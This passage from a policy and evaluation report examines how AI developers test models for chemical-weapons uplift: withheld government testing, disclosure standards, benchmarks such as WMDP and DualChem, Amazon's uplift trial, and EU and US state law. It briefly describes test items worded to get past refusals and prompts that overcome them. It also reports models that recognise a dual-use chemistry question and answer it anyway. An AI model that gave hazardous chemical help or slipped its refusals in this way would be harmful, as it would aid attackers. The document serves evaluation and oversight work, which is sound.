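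These are good reasons not to publish everything, but they don't explain why a company would leave testing to others. Anthropic withholds some biological results and still runs biological tests, and it could do the same with chemistry. Secrecy is a reason to use an outside tester only when that tester has information the company isn't allowed to see, or when testing in-house would give too many employees access to the dangerous material.

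### The nuclear testing partnership

Information about nuclear weapons is the clearest example of what a company isn't allowed to see. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about their design and manufacture is secret from the moment someone creates it, unless the government has declassified it. The secrecy matters because if a hostile state or group got hold of the closely guarded material for a bomb, a lack of design knowledge would be much of what still kept it from building one.

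Secrecy makes it hard for a company to test nuclear risks well. Without the secret information, its staff can't check whether a model's answers are right on the points that matter most. A realistic enough question might itself be secret. Some testing is still possible, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have shown, but only within the limits that OpenAI acknowledged for o3-mini.

Anthropic's arrangement with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) avoids this problem. The NNSA tests the models itself and gives the company only high-level findings, which are not published. Anthropic wrote that the results help the two organisations develop safety measures together. The arrangement lets people with the necessary clearance examine the models, and the company can improve its safeguards without learning the secrets behind the findings.

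This arrangement leaves Anthropic with less control over the testing. If a new version of the model behaves differently, the company can't fully repeat the agency's test, and it may not know exactly which answers caused concern. The public learns even less. Anthropic gave no nuclear or radiological result for Claude Opus 4, not even whether the agency considered the risk low, so readers had to trust that the testing was adequate and that Anthropic responded properly to it.

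The arrangement is harder to justify for chemistry. Governments keep some work on chemical weapons secret, but no equally broad American law makes information about them secret from the start, and much of the underlying science appears in ordinary journals. Companies can write useful chemistry tests from open sources if they handle the questions carefully. Those tests would still lack some knowledge held by government experts, which is a reason to add a government test to the company's own.

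Outside testing doesn't remove the need for specialists inside the company. The job posts Axios found in July 2026 included one for an analyst to help protect Anthropic's models against misuse for radiological and nuclear harms. Although the NNSA can judge how dangerous an answer is, Anthropic's staff still have to deal with the people who ask for dangerous answers.

### What government institutes have published on chemistry

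In May 2025, Anthropic relied on chemical analysis from two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute. It reported no score or conclusion from either.

Both institutes have published their own work, but little of it fills this gap. In May 2024 the British institute reported that several unnamed models had done about as well as people with PhD-level training on more than 600 private questions in chemistry and biology. Its later *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave separate results for the two subjects. These figures show how quickly leading models are improving, but not what the institute told Anthropic about the chemical risk from Opus 4.

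In December 2024 the two institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 before its full release. It covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, but not chemistry. The institutes may have done chemical tests privately, but published government testing had the same bias towards biology as the companies' reports.

The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the center's partnership with Scale AI has produced DualChem, a chemistry benchmark. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with.

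That choice is some evidence that officials thought chemistry needed more attention, although they may have chosen it only because others already covered biology. The partnership also shows how the two sides can share the work. Fenkell said Scale knew how to build evaluations, while the government understood the risks and could bring people together. He said the government also has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. The questions stay private, he said, so that models can't learn them in advance.

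Relying on outside bodies still carries a risk for the developer. A government institute can lose staff or change its priorities, and a company can't order it to test a new model before a release date. If the institute doesn't test for chemical-weapons risks in time, a developer with no tests of its own must either delay the release or go ahead without test results.

### Checking a result that stays private

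The main objection to withheld tests is that outsiders can't tell whether the result was reassuring or alarming, whether the test was difficult, whether it used the final model, or whether the developer took the advice it received. Sofi doubts that people outside Anthropic and OpenAI will ever see the evaluations by the companies' chemical-weapons specialists. Outsiders have the same problem when a government runs the test and nobody publishes the result.

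McCaslin and colleagues point out that companies in other industries have misled the public with flawed or selective safety evidence. Volkswagen, for example, manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Nothing suggests that an AI developer has faked a chemical-weapons result, but a reader who can see only the developer's conclusion could not tell if one had.

STREAM is a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It distinguishes dangerous content from ordinary facts about how a test was done. Where a detail is too sensitive to publish, STREAM recommends that the developer show it to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and print a statement from that body in the model report.

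The table applies the standard's six subjects to an imagined chemical-weapons benchmark.

| Subject in STREAM | What the developer could publish | What it might show only to an independent body |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The kind of attacker, and the score that would cause concern | The exact step of an attack under test |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, and the graders' qualifications | Most questions and all dangerous answers |
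| Getting the model to do its best | The model version, and whether safeguards were on | Prompts that overcame refusals |
| Performance | The average score, margin of error and number of runs | A breakdown that exposes a particular strength |
| Comparison | The experts' backgrounds and scores | Sensitive examples from their answers |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, any disagreement, and the time allowed for review before release | The detailed reasoning about an attack |

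Almost everything in the middle column would be useless to an attacker but valuable to a reader. For instance, a score of 60% means little without the experts' score, and a low score is less reassuring if the model refused half the questions. Information hazards can justify withholding a chemical question, but not the number of questions or the date of the test.

The Active Site trial shows that researchers can disclose a lot about a sensitive subject. Hong and colleagues published success rates, failures, statistical methods and the conditions in which people worked. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication before authorising it. The board was not wholly independent of the industry, because two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on it. The funders had no authority over the trial's design.

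The value of an outside body's statement depends on the body's access and independence. The statement may add little if the developer chooses the tester, pays for the work and decides which sentence to publish. It is more useful if the tester can describe in its own words what it examined and where it disagreed. SecureBio did much of this for GPT-6.2 Astra when it reported the problem it had found in an early version.

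### What three model reports disclosed

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the standard. If a developer withheld a sensitive detail but provided a third party's statement, the paper counts that detail as disclosed.

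Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met for at least one test, but the count for any single test was much lower. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of longer questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. All these counts include criteria met only partly.

All three developers failed to meet the same seven criteria. None published an example question, a full account of how they got the best performance from the model, or the results that would have changed their overall conclusion. They may have left some of this out because publishing it would be dangerous. Reed and colleagues suggest removing the name of the pathogen from an example question and showing an independent body any prompting methods that could help attackers. The danger in stating which results would have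 led to a stricter rating is harder to see.

Some missing details would change how readers understand the scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 scored 44% and the older o1 scored 35% when SecureBio required the models to find every correct answer. OpenAI had used an easier format, with one correct answer per question, and reported 59% for both models, which suggests no progress.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model, because the experts had taken a harder version of that test. Readers can still judge much better whether to worry from the expert scores than from a comparison with last year's model.

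Claude Opus 4's score on Deloitte's questions about biological weapons is hard to interpret, even though Anthropic published its threshold, because the questions are private. Without an example, a reader can't tell whether they tested memory, planning or the ability to solve practical problems.

The comparison is limited because it covers only three reports, all from before the standard existed, and the companies were among the more open at the time. It also relies on judgement about whether a report meets each criterion, so the researchers discussed their assessments as a group and invited each company's safety team to respond. They thought model reports were becoming more detailed.

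STREAM also exposes poorly described tests better than missing ones. Reed and colleagues scored each benchmark that a report contained, so Anthropic lost no points for having no chemical benchmark. Among the tests they assessed, only WMDP, in Google DeepMind's report, included explicitly chemical questions, and it met just 5 of 19 criteria. A developer could follow STREAM perfectly for every biology test and still publish nothing about chemistry. To close that gap, the developer would have to list each hazard its safety claim covers and state who tested for it, when, and on which version of the model.

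## What existing chemistry tests measure and what they have found

Researchers have published several tests of what AI models can do with hazardous chemistry. Most measure what a model knows or whether it refuses to answer. A few measure how much a model helps a person, but these assess only written answers or plans.

### WMDP's chemistry questions

The chemistry test that appears most often in developers' reports is part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public benchmark that Google DeepMind and xAI have both used. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that academics and technical consultants wrote the chemistry questions, along with larger sets on biology and cybersecurity, for more than $200,000 in total. They began with a threat model, which lists the stages an attacker would go through from getting materials to using the weapon, and then wrote questions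 that might come up at each stage. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses will score about 25%.

The questions are public, so the writers asked about knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind. In chemistry, one topic can include both harmless and very sensitive questions, and they chose some near the boundary between the two. The team removed anything that experts flagged as too sensitive. Two more specialists then checked each biology and chemistry question, and the team reviewed the whole set against US export controls with outside lawyers.

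The Shanghai AI Lab used a version with 408 chemistry questions, while Li and colleagues break down a version with 412. Of those 412, almost a third (130) test general knowledge, and only 21 cover analysis and verification, the stage at which a chemist checks whether an experiment produced the right substance. A model could get all 21 wrong and still score 95%. The set also covers explosives as well as poisons, so a single score combines two hazards.

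The Shanghai laboratory's best result in chemistry, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, was 79.4%, compared with 43.3% for human experts. Allowing for lucky guesses makes the gap look even wider. Suppose that people and models either know an answer or pick one of the four at random. Then:

score = share known + (1 − share known) ÷ 4

On that assumption, the experts knew about 24% of the answers and the model knew about 73%, three times as many. The assumption is too simple, because people can often rule out one or two options, and the baseline came from only two experts. But the gap is large enough that by mid-2025 the best models probably knew more of this material than the specialists who took the test.

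Later models have little room to improve on the test. A score of 79.4% leaves 84 wrong answers out of 408, and some of those questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. Biology tests have the same problem. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. They found that many tasks no longer give useful information, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks. The same analysis of WMDP's chemistry questions would show how many still give useful information.

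### What a WMDP score shows

A low score on WMDP, as on other benchmarks, is more informative than a high one. Li and colleagues point out that a model with a high score may still be unable to put the facts together in the right order.

That makes WMDP a rule-out evaluation, and it can't rule out much for models that score almost 80%. It is more useful for small or specialised models, which may still score poorly. Even then, a low score is less reassuring if the model refused some questions or if users can connect it to a search engine.

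The test also relies on the assumption that models that can answer questions about harmless neighbouring facts tend to be able to answer questions about the dangerous ones. Li and colleagues checked this in biology by privately giving two models 122 questions they had removed as too sensitive. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after the researchers tried to erase the models' hazardous knowledge. This is decent evidence that the public biology questions can stand in for the sensitive ones. The check did not include chemistry, where the link could be weaker or stronger.

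In the erasing experiment, Li and colleagues used unlearning to try to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The biology score of one model, Yi-34B, fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to what guessing would score. The researchers did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure whether the benefit would justify the damage to the model's general abilities.

### Tests of toxicity and explosives

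The Shanghai laboratory's other chemistry tests included questions on toxicity and safety, and a task in which the model predicts whether a molecule is toxic. Predicting toxicity matters because systems built to find medicines can also be used to look for poisons, as researchers showed in earlier work cited in *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025).

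A high score on toxicity prediction shows that a model can often tell harmful compounds from harmless ones. Drug companies want this ability to drop dangerous candidates early, but it is only a small part of what an attacker would need. A low score offers some reassurance about novel chemical weapons but very little about known ones, because their toxicity is already in reference books.

*EAIRA* (2025) describes another test, CHEMRISK, which covers the chemistry of energetic materials such as explosives. Its makers developed it with experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In early results on part of the test, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, both scored 0.6 on questions about making molecules. Because o1 was designed to reason at length before answering, the tie could mean that reasoning didn't help, or that the sample was too small to show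 a difference. OpenAI has since replaced both models. The test may become useful as its makers extend it, but explosives and poisons harm people in different ways, and a model's score on explosives is only indirect evidence of its ability with poisons.

### Refusal tests

*ChemSafetyBench* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to measure both the accuracy and the safety of models' answers about chemistry. Its more than 30,000 items cover the properties of chemicals, whether particular uses are legal, and how to make substances. Some are worded to get past a model's refusals.

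A model that knows more chemistry is less likely to injure a student by wrongly answering whether a chemical is safe to handle, but it is also more dangerous when an attacker asks for help. Good scores on questions about chemical properties and legal status are therefore reassuring about accidents, but they don't show that a model is safe from misuse. Readers need to look at the refusal results separately to judge that.

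The number of items is also less impressive if many of them are the same sentence with different chemical names. *SciHazard* (2026) criticises existing scientific safety tests for relying mainly on knowledge questions and templated requests, arguing that they test factual recall instead of realistic misuse. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis* calls ChemSafetyBench's findings provisional because they have not been peer reviewed, but agrees that chemistry needs its own safety tests.

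SOSBench, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2025, is another set of hazardous requests with a separate chemistry part. The Shanghai laboratory ran that part alongside harmful questions from SciKnowEval. The two sets gave opposite results when the laboratory compared refusals in chemistry and biology, so a statement such as "the model refuses 90% of dangerous chemistry requests" means very little unless the reader knows which requests the tester used.

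A high refusal rate shows that a model recognises and declines that kind of request, but not that it would refuse the same request in different words. A high rate may also come from excessive caution, since a model that refused every chemistry question would get a perfect score. Testers can check for this by including harmless questions that look similar, as Amazon did in its set of chemical images.

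A low refusal rate is harder to interpret, because the answers may be vague, wrong or freely available. Researchers have to judge how much help the answers contain, and when there are thousands they usually use another language model to do it. *SciHazard* argues that such graders lack the expertise for specialised subjects and rely on superficial features of the text. They could then rate a confident but useless answer as dangerous, or a short, accurate one as harmless. *SciHazard* proposes a grader that first looks up relevant material and compares the answer with it. The paper reports that this grader agrees with human experts better than the other methods tested, but other researchers have yet to confirm this.

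Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, publishes chemical scores in its safeguard tracker. These scores measure how well a model's protections hold up, not what the model could do without them.

### DualChem

DualChem tests models on questions they shouldn't always refuse. Sehwag (2026) explains in *Introducing DualChem* that many real chemistry questions have both legitimate and harmful uses, and that the person asking may give no sign of which they have in mind. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests. The data and testing company Scale AI published DualChem on 28 October 2026, about 20 months after signing its research agreement with the NIST centre.

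Chemists, most with advanced degrees, developed the 600 questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. Government specialists advised on the scope and categories. The questions cover molecular design, laboratory procedures, purification, validation and the handling of information.

Scale ran more than 30 leading models on the questions. The best scored about 67%, roughly twice the score of people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who got about 32% without a model. The models averaged about 50%, but that figure is less useful because it depends on how many weak models Scale included.

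A high DualChem score shows that a model can answer practical questions of interest to working chemists. The questions are private, which is an advantage over WMDP. But they cover dual-use chemistry in general, so a model could do well on them and still fail at the problems specific to a weapon. A low score is good evidence that a model would be a poor assistant in a chemistry laboratory, if the model tried to answer. DualChem compares models with people who hold a first degree, so it doesn't show how they would compare with specialists, which is the comparison that matters for thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-2.

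More surprisingly, the models often identified a question as potentially dual-use and then gave a substantive answer anyway. Sehwag reports only a weak connection between recognising a risk and refusing to answer.

If most people who ask a question are students or drug researchers, a sensible model will often notice the risk and still help. Whether a model becomes more careful as the risk grows is therefore a better test than whether it answers. Sehwag told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse when the benefit was low and the risk high, and to answer more often when the benefit was high and the risk low, but "we actually don't see this dependency."

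Scale also asked the models to rate the severity of the risk in different scenarios, and their ratings agreed only weakly with those of experts. This may explain the first result, because a model that can't distinguish serious risks from minor ones can't base its refusals on the difference. However, experts may disagree with each other about ambiguous questions, which would limit how closely any model could match them. Sehwag's announcement gives no figure for how often the experts disagreed.

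These findings are a good reason for developers not to rely on a model's own refusals in chemistry. They don't show how a product behaves when the company adds separate filters, because a filter can block an answer that the model would otherwise give.

### How DualChem measures uplift

The people with chemistry degrees raised their score from about 32% to about 48% with help from a language model, an uplift of 16 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5.

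This test involves people, but it differs a good deal from the uplift trials that Anthropic, Meta and Amazon have run. The participants answered separate questions, so they didn't have to choose a goal, work out which questions to ask, or notice that an early mistake had spoiled a later step. Someone planning a project has to do all three, and a model may be worse at helping with them than with a single well-written question.

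The participants were also more qualified than those in some other trials. A completed chemistry degree would have disqualified them from the chemical part of Amazon's trial, which was for people who had taken at least one college-level chemistry course but had not finished a degree. They are closer to the people Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold describes, so the result is more relevant to that threshold than to what a complete beginner could do.

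Sehwag's announcement doesn't include how many people took part, how long they had, or whether those without a model could search the internet. The last omission matters most because, if that group worked from memory, some of the 16 points may reflect help that any search engine could have given.

The people with a model scored about the same as the average model working alone, and 19 points below the best one. They may have used a weaker model or failed to get the best out of a strong one. Scale's earlier biology trial, *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), found signs of the second problem. The models often did better alone than with a beginner in charge, even though beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, on tasks done entirely on a computer. If the same is true in chemistry, the human score will understate what a more skilful user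 could achieve with the same model.

Biology trials also show how much the task can affect the result. The ratio was 4.16 in Scale's computer-based trial and 2.53 in Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models made no clear difference. The trials used different models, people and measures, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the benefit shrinks as the task gets closer to practical work. Chemistry has results for questions and plans but none from a laboratory, so DualChem's ratio of 1.5 could be well above what a person would gain in laboratory work.

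### Amazon's threshold method

Gupta and colleagues designed Amazon's trial around "threshold exceedance criteria". These are rules, set before the trial, for who may take part, what kind of attack the plans must cover, and how much improvement counts as serious. They are meant to stop a company from deciding what counts as alarming after it has seen its results.

In the chemical part, 45 people planned with the model from the start and 92 planned without it. On the second day, 45 of those 92 revised their plans with the model's help. All participants worked from the same scenario, which had a lone attacker with a small fixed budget. Two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security judged the accuracy and completeness of each stage of a plan and estimated its chance of success. Another expert joined them if their scores were too far apart.

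Amazon's standard for material uplift was strict because the same measure had to meet every part of it, for both new and revised plans. The test of statistical significance also corrected for the number of comparisons, since checking enough measures will turn up a few differences by chance. With 20 measures, the usual correction would lower the accepted chance of a false alarm on each from 1 in 20 to 1 in 400. The minimum improvement was a tenth of the scale, or ten percentage points on an estimated chance of success.

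This strict rule makes a positive result convincing, but a negative result doesn't show that the model gave no help. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model raised the estimated success of revised plans from 20% to 40%, but that of new plans only from 20% to 25%. Because the new plans missed the ten-point mark, the test would show no material uplift, even though an attacker could easily write a first draft without the model and then ask it for improvements. The chemical result was a milder case of this, with a near miss on revised plans.

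Amazon used three supporting measures as well. Each has limits that affect the chemical results:

- *Expert-level instruction.* The threshold was 10% of model-assisted plans, and chemistry reached 69%. All four kinds of weapon passed, so the threshold was too low to tell them apart, although the percentages themselves differ.
- *Practical guidance.* A computer searched the conversations for certain instructional and technical words. Chemistry scored 97.8%, but almost any long conversation about a laboratory subject would probably contain such words.
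- *Chance of success.* The experts' cautious estimate was 11% for delivering the chemical weapon and 11% for causing mass casualties. The first figure fell below its threshold and the second exceeded its own, because Amazon based each threshold on how often past attackers had succeeded.

All three measures assess only plans that people wrote with the model, so they can show that the plans were good but not how much of that was due to the model.

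Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts' percentages are forecasts that no one can check. Gupta and colleagues accept this as a permanent limit on such research. They also expect developers will need to adjust the scoring and thresholds as models improve. The framework will probably stay useful longer than the result, because another company could apply the same rules to a new model and compare the two models, at least roughly.

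### Abilities that the tests leave out

Troubleshooting failed experiments is a large part of laboratory work, and OpenAI's biology tests focus on it. There is no published equivalent for weapons-related chemistry. Amazon's work comes closest, but its participants revised written plans and had no failed experiment to explain. Some of DualChem's questions may involve troubleshooting, though Sehwag doesn't score it separately. Expert red teaming, such as the three chemists' work on Mythos 5.1, can also include some troubleshooting, but without producing a reproducible figure.

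None of the hazard tests described here requires a model to work from experimental data. Tests for drug research show that developers could measure this ability. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduces MedChemBench, a set of 99 problems based on 117 papers and patents. The model receives drawings of molecules and results from earlier experiments, then has to explain the results, choose between compounds or predict what later experiments found. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2%.

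The size of that gain matters for safety because a developer that tracked only biology wouldn't have seen it. But a medicinal chemistry score can't replace a hazard test. The problems come from published research, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. OpenAI also gives the model measured values, which are easier to use than an instrument's raw output. A hazard test could use the same format with harmless unpublished experiments and raw readings such as spectra.

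Practical work is the hardest ability to test, for the same legal and safety reasons that limit trials with beginners. The need for practical skill may become less of a barrier if models can operate laboratory equipment themselves. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis* recommends separating what a model can suggest from what the equipment is allowed to do, limiting the available chemicals, and including an independent emergency stop. In such a laboratory, evaluators would have to test the equipment's controls as well as the model.

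The table shows which of five abilities needed in a real project each test measures, with a dash for those it doesn't. None of the tests measures the abilities in the last two columns, and almost none measures fault-finding. Private tests, including those of the UK AI Security Institute, may fill some of the gaps.

| Test | Recall | Planning | Fault-finding | Reading instrument data | Practical work |
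|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, chemistry part | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Shanghai AI Lab's toxicity tests | Yes, with some prediction | – | – | – | – |
| CHEMRISK (explosives) | Yes, with some reasoning | – | – | – | – |
| ChemSafetyBench | Yes, alongside refusal | – | – | – | – |
| SOSBench, chemistry part | – (refusal only) | – | – | – | – |
| DualChem | Yes | Partly, in questions about procedures | No separate score | – | – |
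| Amazon's trial, chemical part | Indirectly | Yes | Partly, in revising a written plan | – | – |

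## What laws, codes and the chemical weapons treaty require

Neither the European Union's rules nor the state laws of California and New York expressly order AI developers to test for chemical weapons separately. The EU comes closest, because companies that sign its code of practice must evaluate their models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The two states require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but mostly let them choose the tests. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds countries, and its enforcing body can't make a company test a model.

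### CBRN risks in the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" that come with their capabilities. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these duties into detailed commitments. The chairs who drafted the chapter assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *AI Act Documents*, on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website.

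Signing the Code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed all of it, and xAI signed only this chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Signatories must look for systemic risks particular to their own model and assess four that the Code specifies for everyone. CBRN is one of the four, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. A signatory therefore can't drop the category just because it thinks an attack is unlikely. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example of the policy signatories have to write, describes the risk as enabling CBRN "attacks or accidents", which is broader than helping someone build a weapon.

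For each risk they identify, signatories must run model evaluations that are at least state of the art and "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk". The evaluations must include some open-ended testing, to catch abilities that nobody thought to look for. The Code's examples include question sets, red teaming and human uplift studies, so a virology quiz and a chemist's session with the model both count as model evaluations.

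The list of examples also includes "proxy evaluations for classified materials". This example fits nuclear weapons, where a company may have to write questions without seeing the classified information. It is little help to a developer that uses biology tests to rate chemical weapons, because secrecy is usually not the obstacle there.

### Whether biology tests can cover the whole category

It is unclear whether the Code requires developers to test models for chemical weapons risk, mainly because it lists CBRN as a single risk. A developer could argue that it has evaluated "the systemic risk" once it has tested for biological weapons, the part it considers most dangerous. It could then cover chemical weapons with other kinds of evidence the Code accepts, such as expert interviews and literature reviews. The Code also states that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, which supports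 spending more on biology.

The opposite reading relies on the word "appropriate". A virology test is not an obvious way to find out whether a model can help with a chemical weapon, and Amazon's researchers concluded from a trial across all four kinds of weapon that each needs its own evaluation. Signatories also agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks. They accept that they will often have to use state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can "conclusively" rule out the risk. Chemistry question sets and a chemical uplift trial already exist, so it is hard to argue that the state of the art covers only biology.

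The second reading is more persuasive, at least for a leading model. A developer would have a better case for biology-only testing if its model were so weak across the sciences that a chemistry test would be unlikely to change the conclusion. But the wording is ambiguous, and a regulator could reasonably accept a modest chemistry test alongside a much larger biology programme.

The Code's rules on thresholds make biology-only testing harder to defend. For CBRN, signatories must define measurable risk levels based on what the model can do, including at least one level higher than the model has reached. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments. A developer that judges chemical risk only from a biology score has little basis for deciding how large that margin should be.

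Before release, signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. For a developer that tests only for biological hazards, one such condition is that the model's chemistry abilities have improved faster than its biology abilities. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples let the AI Office see whether an evaluation labelled "CBRN" contains any chemistry, even if the public can't.

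The Code also regulates how hard evaluators must try to bring out a model's abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), their methods must match both the model's expected use and the capabilities of people who might misuse it. Evaluators might, for example, give the model tools or more computing time. The requirement prevents a developer from relying on a half-hearted chemistry test, but it doesn't help if the developer runs no chemistry test.

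### Where the Code allows less testing

Signatories don't have to repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and small companies may report in less detail, but neither rule does much for a large developer that has never tested for chemical weapons.

According to the Kris Yotam Wiki's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories don't need independent evaluators if they show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if they can't find a suitably qualified evaluator. The second exception could easily apply to chemical weapons, because few chemical weapons specialists have also worked with AI models.

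The "similarly safe" exception could let a company repeat a testing gap from one model to the next, because the comparison depends partly on benchmark scores. Suppose a company tests its first model only in biology and the AI Office raises no objection. If its second model gets the same biology scores, the company might treat it as similarly safe for CBRN as a whole, although neither model has a chemistry score. The company has to justify the comparison in its report, which gives the AI Office a chance to object.

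### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information from a company, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model on the EU market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

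The Commission's power to evaluate models matters most for chemical weapons. If a developer has results only from biology tests, the Commission doesn't have to accept the developer's inference about chemistry. It could commission its own chemical test.

Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website. The extra year applies to Claude Opus 4 but not to models released since August 2025, such as GPT-6 Astra.

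### Chemical weapons in the California and New York laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. The statutory text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as one in which the model gives "expert-level assistance" with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

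*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, shows that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Chemical weapons meet this definition more easily than one based on pandemics. The Tokyo subway attack killed 13 people, and more than 5,000 sought medical care. It would pass the 50-person mark if just 38 of the survivors who sought care had serious injuries. The anthrax letters of 2001, with 22 victims, would fall short. A developer can therefore prioritize biology because of pandemic risk, but it can't claim that the two laws cover only events on that scale.

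"Expert-level assistance" is harder to define. New York's list of definitions doesn't explain the phrase, and evaluators have used similar words for different standards. The three chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 disagreed widely about how helpful it was. Amazon's experts rated the instructions in most of the model-assisted chemical plans as expert level, even though the trial found no material uplift.

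Both laws also exclude risks from publicly accessible information, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes for California. New York's exclusion covers information that people can find "in a substantially similar form" elsewhere. This could matter in chemistry, where much of the science is in ordinary journals. But a model that adapts published facts to someone's specific problem may be giving help that no journal provides. A developer would have to test its model to find out whether it gives such help, ideally by comparing what people can do with the model and with a search engine.

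### Following a published framework

Neither state prescribes particular tests. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and implement a framework describing their approach to a list of subjects, according to CalMatters' *SB 53*. They must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of a model. The word "any" allows for developers that have not assessed chemical weapons and so have nothing to summarise about them.

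New York's wording is slightly more demanding. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the Assembly's version of the amendments, requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer handles each subject, including how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it uses outside assessors. With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of the assessments it made under its framework and the results. This requirement depends on developers assessing their models, but it doesn't set a minimum number of tests or list hazards that must each be tested.

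The framework becomes binding once the developer publishes it. In New York, a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Whether biology-only testing is lawful therefore depends heavily on what the developer has promised:

| What the framework promises | Position of a large developer that tests only biology |
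|---|---|
| Separate tests for chemical weapons | In breach, because it isn't following its framework |
| Biology tests as an indicator for chemical weapons | Probably compliant, if it describes the method accurately |
| Biology tests, with no mention of chemical weapons | Unclear, because the legal definition of catastrophic risk includes chemical weapons |

This arrangement can discourage ambitious promises, since a company that commits to chemistry tests takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. But a published framework lets customers, journalists and legislators see when a company has promised less. New York requires companies to publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days, so a company can't quietly drop a commitment to test for chemical weapons.

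Both states also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban may limit developers that test only biology more than the framework rules do. A company that has run only virology tests takes little legal risk by saying that it infers its chemical rating from biology. Saying that "CBRN evaluations" found no dangerous ability is riskier, because a reader would probably assume that the tests covered all four kinds of weapon. New York exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company could cite the general correlation between biology and chemistry scores in its defense, but a court would have to decide whether that was enough.

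Companies can remove sensitive details from what they publish. In New York, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. A developer can therefore withhold the details of an alarming chemical result, but it can't use this rule to hide that it never ran a test.

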